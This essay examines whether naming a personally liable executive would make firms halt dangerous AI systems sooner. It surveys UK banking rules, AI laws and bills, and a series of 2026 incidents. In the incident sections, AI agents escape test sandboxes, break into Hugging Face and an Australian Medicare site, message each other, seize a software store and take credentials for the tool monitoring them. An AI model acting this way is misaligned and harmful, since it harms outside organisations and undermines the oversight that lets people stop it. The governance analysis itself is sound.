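In November 2026 the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England began consulting jointly on cyber risk guidance. Attackers now use AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses faster than many firms can repair them, so a bank may have to cut off a system within minutes. Even if this protects its data, the bank could still get into trouble with its regulators.

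The difficulty comes from operational resilience rules, which require firms to identify their important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm to customers or markets becomes intolerable. Taking systems offline to contain an attack can push a service past that limit, "with regulatory consequences", as A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) notes.

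Suppose a bank has set a tolerance of 24 hours for disruption to payments. Its staff see signs that an attacker's AI agent is inside the payments system, but they cannot tell how far it has got. Disconnecting the system and rebuilding it safely would take 36 hours. The chief operations officer risks investigation whether or not she disconnects it. If she does, the bank will exceed its tolerance by 12 hours and some customers will miss rent payments. If she doesn't, the attacker may steal money or data, and the regulators may ask why she did not act.

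An executive could be tempted to wait, because a service that has been down for 36 hours is a certain and measurable failure, while the damage from waiting might never happen. But exceeding a tolerance would not by itself make her personally liable. She would have a strong defence if she had recorded the evidence, the options and her reasons on Friday night.

The draft guidance would help with some of this, because the regulators want firms to have clear authority for decisions during an incident, even when information is incomplete, and to assess and document the risks of steps such as taking core systems offline. A&O Shearman cautions that, although the regulators again promise not to use hindsight, any later review will start from a bad outcome. It advises firms to settle in advance who can authorise a shutdown that may exceed a tolerance, how quickly that person can decide outside office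 hours, and when to tell the board.

The decision to halt an AI system is harder when a supplier is involved, because the supplier has most of the information. A bank may have to decide whether to cut the supplier's connection while the supplier is sending all its customers the same holding statement. The draft guidance confirms that senior management remains accountable when it relies on third parties.

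The guidance would not introduce new rules, and it concerns attacks on any kind of system. But the same conflict would arise if the bank's own AI were the problem. If a model that screens payments for fraud malfunctioned and the bank had no other way to screen them, switching it off could stop the payments. A fallback that staff have practised using would do more to resolve this conflict than clarifying who is liable.

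### Supervising a model that nobody can fully explain

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance: Putting the Human in the Loop* (2021), Ross Buckley, Dirk Zetzsche, Douglas Arner and Brian Tang argue for using personal responsibility to deal with opaque AI. They write that people may not understand how a "black box" system reaches its results, and so may fail to foresee or notice bad ones. Regulators find it even harder than firms to see inside such systems. The article therefore proposes making managers inside the firm answerable, so that nobody can use the black box as a defence.

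The argument depends on incentives. If a head of lending knows that blaming the model will not excuse her, she has a reason to demand tests and explanations before accepting it, and to reject it if the supplier cannot provide them. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards applied the same reasoning to bankers who pleaded ignorance, though here the ignorance may be genuine.

Critics object that managers cannot supervise what they do not understand. The Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of AI tools because the tools were complex and opaque. Addleshaw Goddard adds that detailed checks may be unrealistic if the technology belongs to a supplier that keeps its workings secret. If no amount of care would have revealed the fault, a penalty would depend on bad luck, and the threat of one could not have made the manager more careful.

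The objection is weaker when a firm can measure the results. A head of lending can see that a model is refusing more people who resemble good borrowers without knowing why it refused a particular person. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms cannot always explain complex systems in technical detail, but wants them to show that outcomes are good.

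It is much stronger when harm is rare, slow to appear or hard to measure. A model could pass every weekly test and still fail badly in a market crash that none of the tests included. A manager could limit how much the firm relied on such a model, but would have little basis for deciding when to stop it. The reasonable-steps test would at least protect the manager from liability for a fault that nobody could have found.

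A human in the loop can also mean an employee who approves each decision, but the FCA warns firms not to rely on this too much. It says that if staff keep having to correct a model, the firm should consider changing the model or how it is used. Buckley, Zetzsche, Arner and Tang mainly want someone with the power to insist on that change.

### No AI case against an individual yet

As of late November 2026, neither the FCA nor the PRA appears to have penalised an individual over an AI system. They rarely announce investigations into individuals while these are under way, so one could already have begun. In July 2025, Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) could discuss only what such enforcement might look like. Davidson's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (2026) reported that, after the FCA's October findings, lawyers warned that the regulator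 was poised to crack down on failings it had detected at more than 200 firms. These lawyers advise on such cases, so their warning is weak evidence that any will follow.

The closest precedent is still the PRA's fine on Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, for relying too readily on suppliers' assurances. The PRA fined him without a special rule about computer migrations, and it would not need one about AI to fine a senior manager who accepted a model because of a supplier's letter. However, Abarca had to decide about one migration on a date fixed in advance, so his case gives little guidance to someone who has to judge a new version of a model every week. FCA investigations usually take so long that a case opened in 2026 might not provide that guidance until 2031.

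## Which technology and AI laws name a responsible person?

Few AI laws name a responsible person. The laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, impose duties on the company, and none in force appears to make one executive personally liable for failing to halt a system. California came closest in 2024 with a bill that would have required a shutdown capability, designated senior staff and a signed statement, but the governor vetoed it. Laws on online safety and cyber security punish individuals, though mostly for ignoring a regulator.

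The table sorts the main measures by whether they name a person, require a signature, give power to stop a system, or punish an individual.

| Measure | Name | Signature | Power to stop | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Senior staff chosen by the developer | Technology chief or someone more senior | Developer and cloud host must be able to shut down | None |
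| California's SB 53 (2025) | None | None | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Apparently none | Apparently none | None | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Executives chosen by the company | None | Company agrees not to proceed if risks are unacceptable | None |
| China's algorithm registry (2022) | Person responsible for algorithm security | None separate from the filing | Regulator can order a suspension | Under a separate law |
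| US rule on federal agencies' AI (2025) | Chief AI officer | Written waiver | Use must stop without compliance or a waiver | None |
| UK Online Safety Act (2023) | Senior manager, if the regulator asks | None | Courts can restrict a service | Fine or prison in narrow cases |
| EU's NIS2 directive (2022) | The whole management body | Management approves security measures | Authorities can suspend some permissions | Liability and temporary bans |
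| White House accord (2026) | A board committee | None | None stated | None |

### California's shutdown bill

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", meaning the ability to stop the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

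The bill also required companies running large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using. This gave shutdown duties to two of the organisations that might otherwise wait for each other, but the bill didn't specify which should act first.

The developer also had to write a safety protocol describing "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". It then had to follow the protocol as written, "including by designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". For example, if the protocol said that the developer would shut down a model that copied itself to an outside server, the developer would have broken the law by leaving such a model running. Under the UK's duty of responsibility, an individual can be held responsible only if there is an underlying breach of this kind.

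A separate clause required a compliance statement signed by "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". The developer would have had to send it to the state's Attorney General within 30 days of first releasing a model and every year afterwards. The statement had to describe what the officer had reviewed and what tests supported it, so an officer who relied on a supplier's letter would have had to disclose this. The signatory did not have to be one of the designated senior staff, and the bill gave neither the signatory nor those staff personal authority to order a shutdown.

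The signature clause changed as the bill went through the California Legislature. An early version required an annual certification by the same class of officer. A later version required the certification to be made "under penalty of perjury", so an officer who knowingly signed a false one could be prosecuted. The final text dropped the perjury clause and called the document a statement of compliance.

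That left civil penalties, which fell on the developer. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could cost up to 10% of the value of the computing power used in training, and later ones up to 30%. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximums would be $20 million and then $60 million. Because an imminent threat was enough, the state could have sought a penalty before any harm occurred.

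The bill would have protected employees, including corporate officers such as a technology chief, from retaliation for reporting unsafe models to authorities such as the Attorney General. It would not have protected a technology chief whom the board dismissed for halting a model, unless he or she had also made a protected report.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it targeted models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

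### What the enacted state laws left out

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the requirements for a shutdown capability, designated senior staff or a signed statement. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides who does what. The company pays any penalty, up to $1 million per violation.

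SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a company writes that its head of safety will suspend a model after a confirmed escape from a test environment, the Attorney General can enforce that commitment. But the law doesn't require a company to write anything so specific, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, and banned them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite much of it to resemble SB 53. The rewrite appears to have removed both provisions. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million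 for later ones. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

In California and New York, then, no duty on a named executive seems to have survived. Illinois has a separate frontier law, SB 315.

Dropping the designated person from the New York law probably mattered less than dropping the rules about when to stop. Neither version would have fined that person, and a company can appoint someone without being required to. But without a legal ban on running a model that is too dangerous, a regulator would struggle to argue that anyone had a duty to halt it.

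### Dividing responsibility under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on who does what inside a frontier developer. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four parts:

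- a board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages the risk;
- the executives who run research and products own the risks from their work;
- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them; and
- internal audit, or an equivalent, checks that the system works.

The executive who monitors the risk must not also run the research or product business. This rule helps with halt decisions because someone senior can then recommend stopping a model without admitting their own mistake.

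However, four parts of the company could know about the same dangerous result, and the code does not give any one of them the final decision. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. A company that wanted one person to be able to take these measures at night or over a weekend would have to arrange that itself.

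The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. The AI Act itself is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to the provider, not to the executive who monitored the risk.

### A name on a register and a chief AI officer

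China requires some companies to name the person responsible for algorithm security. Under rules in force since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. When registering, the company has to give the responsible person's name, position and contact details. Companies also have to register public generative AI services that could have the same effects.

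The regulator therefore knows whom to call in an emergency, which California's law does not guarantee. But registration does not give that person power over the company's chief executive. China's rules on generative AI require the provider to stop producing illegal content when it finds any and to correct the model, but they let the company decide who gives the order. Penalties for individuals come from other laws. Under the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, the people directly responsible for the most serious failures can be fined up to 1 million yuan.

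A US federal rule comes closer to addressing the decision to halt an AI system, although it applies only to federal agencies. Each agency must have a chief AI officer. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards, such as testing and human oversight, to "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing. The officer must explain why meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work, and can revoke the waiver at any time.

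Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for fraud and has not finished testing it by the deadline. The agency should switch the model off unless the chief AI officer acts to keep it running and leaves a record of doing so.

This default is only a legal requirement, so the software keeps running until someone notices that the deadline has passed and turns it off. The officer works for the agency and may be under pressure to grant a waiver, and the memorandum includes no fine or ban for granting one too easily.

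### Prison for ignoring Ofcom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites and apps to protect users from illegal content and children from other harmful material. It covers some AI services, such as chatbots that search the web or let users share what they generate. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

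Individuals can commit an offence in two main ways, the first of which concerns information. When Ofcom demands information from a company, it can also require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure it complies. If the company fails to answer or gives false information, the named manager is guilty of an offence unless he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The more serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

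The second came from a revolt in January 2023 by Conservative MPs who wanted managers to face prison for failing to protect children. The government agreed to a narrower offence. Ofcom must first investigate, find that the company has breached a relevant duty on child safety, and issue a decision telling it what to do. A company that disobeys without a reasonable excuse commits a crime, and so does any officer who consented to or connived at the offence, or caused it through neglect.

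By that stage the officer has received a clear instruction from a regulator, so nobody can plausibly claim ignorance of the problem. That instruction may come late, because an investigation can take months. Since the offence punishes people for defying an order, it does little about those who delay fixing a problem before any order arrives.

In its codes of practice, Ofcom also recommends that each service name a person accountable to its most senior governing body for compliance, and that larger and riskier services write statements of responsibilities for senior staff, an idea also found in the SMCR. A service that follows the codes counts as complying with the Act, but it can choose other measures that are equally effective. A manager does not commit an offence simply by being the accountable person at a company that breaks the rules.

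Ofcom has so far penalised companies. In October 2025, for example, it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged a senior manager under the Act. This may be because companies with UK offices usually answer these requests, and because it is hard to prosecute managers of companies with no UK presence.

### Management liability for cyber security

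NIS2, an EU directive on cyber security, requires the management bodies of important organisations to approve and oversee security measures and to take training. Members of these bodies can be liable for their organisation's breaches of these security duties. The directive covers cloud and data-centre companies, including some hosts that could cut off an AI system.

The directive also provides a way to temporarily remove the chief executive of one of the most critical organisations. If a national authority's earlier orders have not worked, it sets a deadline for the organisation to fix the problem. If the organisation misses the deadline, the authority can ask the competent body or court to bar the chief executive or legal representative from managing it until it complies. Because compliance ends the ban, the executive still has a reason to act after missing the deadline, which a fine for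 past conduct would not provide.

It is unknown whether NIS2 works. Many EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for putting it into national law, and there is no well-known case of an authority using the ban. NIS2 also makes a management body responsible, so board members could still wait for each other to act.

The UK government chose not to copy this part of NIS2. Its cyber security bill, introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centres and allow fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. But Shelby's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) points out that the bill contained no equivalent duty on boards. The government relied instead on a voluntary governance code and letters to large companies. A UK data centre could therefore be fined heavily for poor security without any director having a specific duty under the bill.

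### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. Each company should also "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems.

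The accord does not ask for a named executive, a signed certificate or authority to shut a model down. The committee has to see that the company deals with problems, which could include halting a model, but a committee that meets to read reports is poorly suited to acting quickly. Its members would also share the responsibility.

Independence from management still has some value, because outside directors would have no launch decision of their own to defend. The committee could also appoint someone in advance to act between its meetings, although the accord does not suggest this.

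According to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord creates no legal requirement, imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding". PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies also do not have to publish their audit results. Outsiders therefore may not find out if a company ignores its auditor's findings.

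The wording is weak too. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding national security agreements with companies notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the controls. The official argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove such a statement false. The later wording, that the companies "are committed to doing this", is firmer, but the accord doesn't define adequate controls, so a company could claim to have met the commitment with very modest ones. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) similarly criticizes the pact for letting companies set the scope of their own oversight.

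Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies could stop an AI system because they run two of the largest cloud businesses. Even if the accord became law as it stands, it would cover companies that train and deploy frontier models but would not specify when a cloud host should cut one off.

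### Bills in Congress since September

AI executives could go to prison under two bills introduced in the autumn of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the broader one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September. It would permanently ban AI far more capable than people and pause development of other advanced models until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* (2026). "Company decisionmakers" who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems or make them inoperable.

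The bill combines a personal penalty with an outside power to stop a system, and it includes the underlying ban that SB 53 lacks. But recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. The banned systems include those able to plan and carry out actions that could end human control, and an executive might have only ambiguous test results about whether a model could do that. The threat of 20 years in prison could persuade an executive to stop training early, but it could also persuade an executive to avoid running the tests.

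The other bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, deals with hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would make the agents' developers and operators criminally and civilly liable. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to block an operator or developer.

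"Had reason to know" is much easier to prove than the actual knowledge that Sarbanes-Oxley requires. An executive who avoided reading the test results could not use that ignorance as a defence. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time", but as reported it targets developers and operators, which are usually companies. Prosecutors would still have to connect the failure to a particular person, which would be easier if the company had a named accountable executive.

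The bill would add to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the Act already has a recklessness standard. But the existing offence applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage. It is unclear how this would apply if an AI agent broke in and no employee had intended it to.

Other proposals provide for halting AI systems without naming a responsible executive. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to comply. The bill would revive the shutdown capability from SB 1047 and add a government power to order its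 use.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an independent evaluator who finds an imminent danger would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the danger must be of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal body could order a halt. This would prevent several agencies from waiting for each other, but a model already causing harm could cause much more during those 72 hours and the court case. The company could stop sooner, but these reports mention no executive with a duty to do so.

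Senators have also discussed a general "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). UK senior managers have the same difficulty working out what a similar phrase requires, despite ten years of guidance and cases. All these proposals face a president who has repeatedly rejected new AI rules.

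### The case for making executives pay

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the most developed liability scheme. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, wants strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Developers of weaker or more limited systems could qualify for "safe harbors", under which the ordinary rules would apply and a victim would have to prove fault. The scheme is meant to compensate victims and to make companies prefer safer kinds of AI.

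Liability for the most dangerous systems would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full loss from any company responsible for it. If a court held both the developer and the operator of an AI system responsible for $1 billion of damage, and the developer could pay only $300 million, the operator would owe the remaining $700 million. The operator therefore can't safely assume that the developer will deal with a problem. This is one of the few proposals that addresses companies deferring to each other as well as people deferring to each other within a company.

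Aguirre proposes personal liability for executives and board members only in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases. An executive who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly would not be liable, although the company would. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, would punish executives who "knowingly put the public at risk". That standard is easier to defend as fair, but it gives executives an incentive to avoid learning about risks, as Sarbanes-Oxley did, and ignorance protected some executives under that law. Under a gross negligence standard, an executive who ignored obvious warnings would be liable without proof of what he or she believed.

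Companies and investors raised their main objections during the debate over SB 1047. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, argued that the perjury clause could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not qualify. He was right about the law, but the clause was removed anyway. A small company might reasonably have worried about the cost of proving its honesty, although the final bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from one of these.

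Opponents also said that developers would leave California, and that the law should punish the people who misuse a model rather than those who build it. The argument about misuse is strongest when a criminal uses a general-purpose model for harm without the developer's knowledge. It is much weaker once the developer knows about the misuse and can cut off access, and weaker still when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody asked it to attack.

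Another common fear is that good people will refuse jobs that could lead to prison. UK banks mostly had no trouble filling senior posts under the SMCR, but its usual penalties are fines and bans. A 20-year sentence could deter more candidates, possibly including the cautious ones a safety regime most needs.

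## Would a named executive have stopped AI systems sooner in 2026?

A named executive would probably have made OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, warn the Australian government sooner about one incident in 2026, and might have stopped the company from restarting the tests that led to another. The executive would have found it harder to act on the earliest warning signs, because the people in charge do not seem to have known how significant they were. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic also halted training, tests and a planned release that year, although no law made an executive personally liable for failing to do so.

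A dangerous AI system can keep running because the company has not noticed the problem (detection delay) or has noticed but not yet acted (decision delay). The company can also be slow to tell the people affected (notification delay). An executive's fear of a penalty mainly affects the decision and notification delays, since executives cannot act on a problem they do not know about. It can shorten the detection delay only indirectly, by giving the executive a reason to pay for better monitoring and insist that staff report problems.

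### Who can order a halt

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest post to an accountable executive for AI. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, updated on 8 July 2026, the officer makes sure the company follows its own rules on catastrophic risk, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and reviews major contracts. But the officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. The policy's procedures include no rule for who prevails if they disagree.

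Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve a decision to go ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

The policy does not name the officer, but Anthropic has named him elsewhere. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, according to AI Productivity. A chief science officer who also holds this post may have to halt research he helped to lead. The EU's code of practice separates the two jobs to avoid this conflict. The policy's governance rules set no personal penalty for an officer who lets a dangerous model go ahead.

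The officer also now has fewer fixed rules to apply. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one of its executives said it made little sense to promise this alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company still promises to delay highly capable models in some situations, such as when it is clearly ahead of every competitor, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

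Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. A regulator would find it hard to punish an executive for not using such broad discretion. Making the executive liable would also not address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping the pledge, which was that other companies would carry on.

Responsibility at OpenAI is more collective. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership" accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted at the time that the framework did not identify the group's members. The OpenAI Foundation does name the board committee's chair, Zico Kolter.

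OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. It names no executive who can halt a model alone and sets no penalty for individuals.

In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Alex Goryachev (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says senior staff in separate teams now do this work. These staff may understand the models better than a central team did, but each team could wait for another to object.

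Both companies' frameworks deal mainly with planned decisions about developing and releasing models. Anthropic, for instance, publishes its risk reports every three to six months. The incidents of 2026 happened during tests and training, and the first people who had to decide whether to stop were often much more junior than a named executive.

### Four incidents and their dates

In June, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed limits on its internet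 access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026).

| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Company stopped it | Company told others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | Unclear | 10 September |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Tests on 20 July; all work with the main model by 25 July | 20 July |
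| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Suspended external cyber tests by 31 August | Public statement on 30 July |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Public report by 25 September |

Where the table says "by", the company may have known or acted earlier. At least three months passed between Anthropic's first incident and its public statement, but that interval includes the time taken for both detection and notification. The statement came nine days after OpenAI went public about Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records and discover the incidents.

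### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It had documented the incident internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on papers tabled in Australia in November. Detection therefore took up to 55 days, and notification took at least another 29. OpenAI says the model did not see personal health records.

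A liable executive could most easily have shortened those 29 days. The company knew that something had happened and had little to lose by giving a warning, and by then there may have been nothing left to halt. If one person had been required to tell the system's owner within 72 hours, Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent its message to a publicly available email address. Officials saw it the next day, but it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. An executive who faced a penalty for late notification would have had a reason to phone someone senior, though Australia's government could also have passed the message on faster.

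At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". That suggests OpenAI had been waiting for more information. Personal liability might not always prevent such delays, because an executive who could also be punished for an inaccurate statement might ask lawyers to check every detail first. A law could reduce this risk by requiring a short first notice and allowing the company to correct it later.

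By September, OpenAI was disclosing problems faster, publishing its report on the training-run incident within five days. The comparison with Medicare is imperfect, because a public report is different from a warning to a system's owner. New personal liability does not explain the improvement, but by then OpenAI was dealing with investigators in the United States and an unhappy government in Australia.

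### The warnings before Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company says in its technical report that the agents escaped and searched for material that would help them with the test. The main model involved was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

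Its staff had several chances to stop before the intrusion began on 11 July.

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity in the research network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
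| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared software store | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, then a link to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Most of the delay after the intrusion was in detection. OpenAI took nine days to find evidence that its agents were involved, then stopped the tests and told Hugging Face the same day. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI first responded to the announcement by asking, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. It dates this enquiry to 17 July, although Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it a day earlier.

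But there was also a delay in deciding, if we count from the first warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, staff knew that a test's behaviour had set off a security alarm, but the test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

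OpenAI's report does not say why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, whom they advised, or who had the final say. The staff may have seen signs of hacking as normal because the test required models to behave like hackers.

### What an executive could have changed

If one executive at OpenAI had been personally liable for failing to halt dangerous tests, that person would have had little to lose by stopping the run on 27 June. The run served no customers, so the main consequence would have been late test results. An executive would risk much more by withdrawing a popular product. Even a modest penalty for inaction might have outweighed the delay.

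But the executive would first have had to hear about the problem. OpenAI said that even after the software store failed in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. An internal team had seen the messages more than five weeks earlier. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, so relying on one named person without a deputy on call could have slowed the response.

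Liability might have helped before any of this happened. Under a test like the UK's "reasonable steps", a regulator could ask the executive why staff were not required to report unauthorised internet access to someone with the power to stop the run. An executive who expected that question might have introduced the requirement in the spring. This is plausible, but it depends on the executive foreseeing a kind of failure that OpenAI describes as novel.

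The restart on 7 July is a better case for a named executive. By then the company knew that agents had taken control of one of its systems, and it had interrupted the tests. It could therefore wait safely, as a medicine manufacturer can when it holds back a batch until someone signs for it. Engineers had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet.

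An executive who had to approve the restart in writing could have asked whether anyone had explained the agents' behaviour, as well as whether the repair had worked. Asking might have led the executive to the team that had seen the messages in May. However, an executive under pressure to produce test results might have relied on the engineers' assurances and signed, as TSB's technology chief did before the bank's failed migration.

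After 20 July, the slow part was carrying out the decision. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of prototypes by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the main prototype on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. An executive cannot halt a version that nobody knows is running. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt tests across the company, which would make an executive's order to stop much more useful.

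Waiting also made OpenAI's own defences harder to rely on. Axios reports that on 19 July agents gained access to parts of the company's internal systems, including credentials for the security tool that was monitoring them. The longer a company waits to halt a system, the less it may be able to trust the information it uses to decide.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

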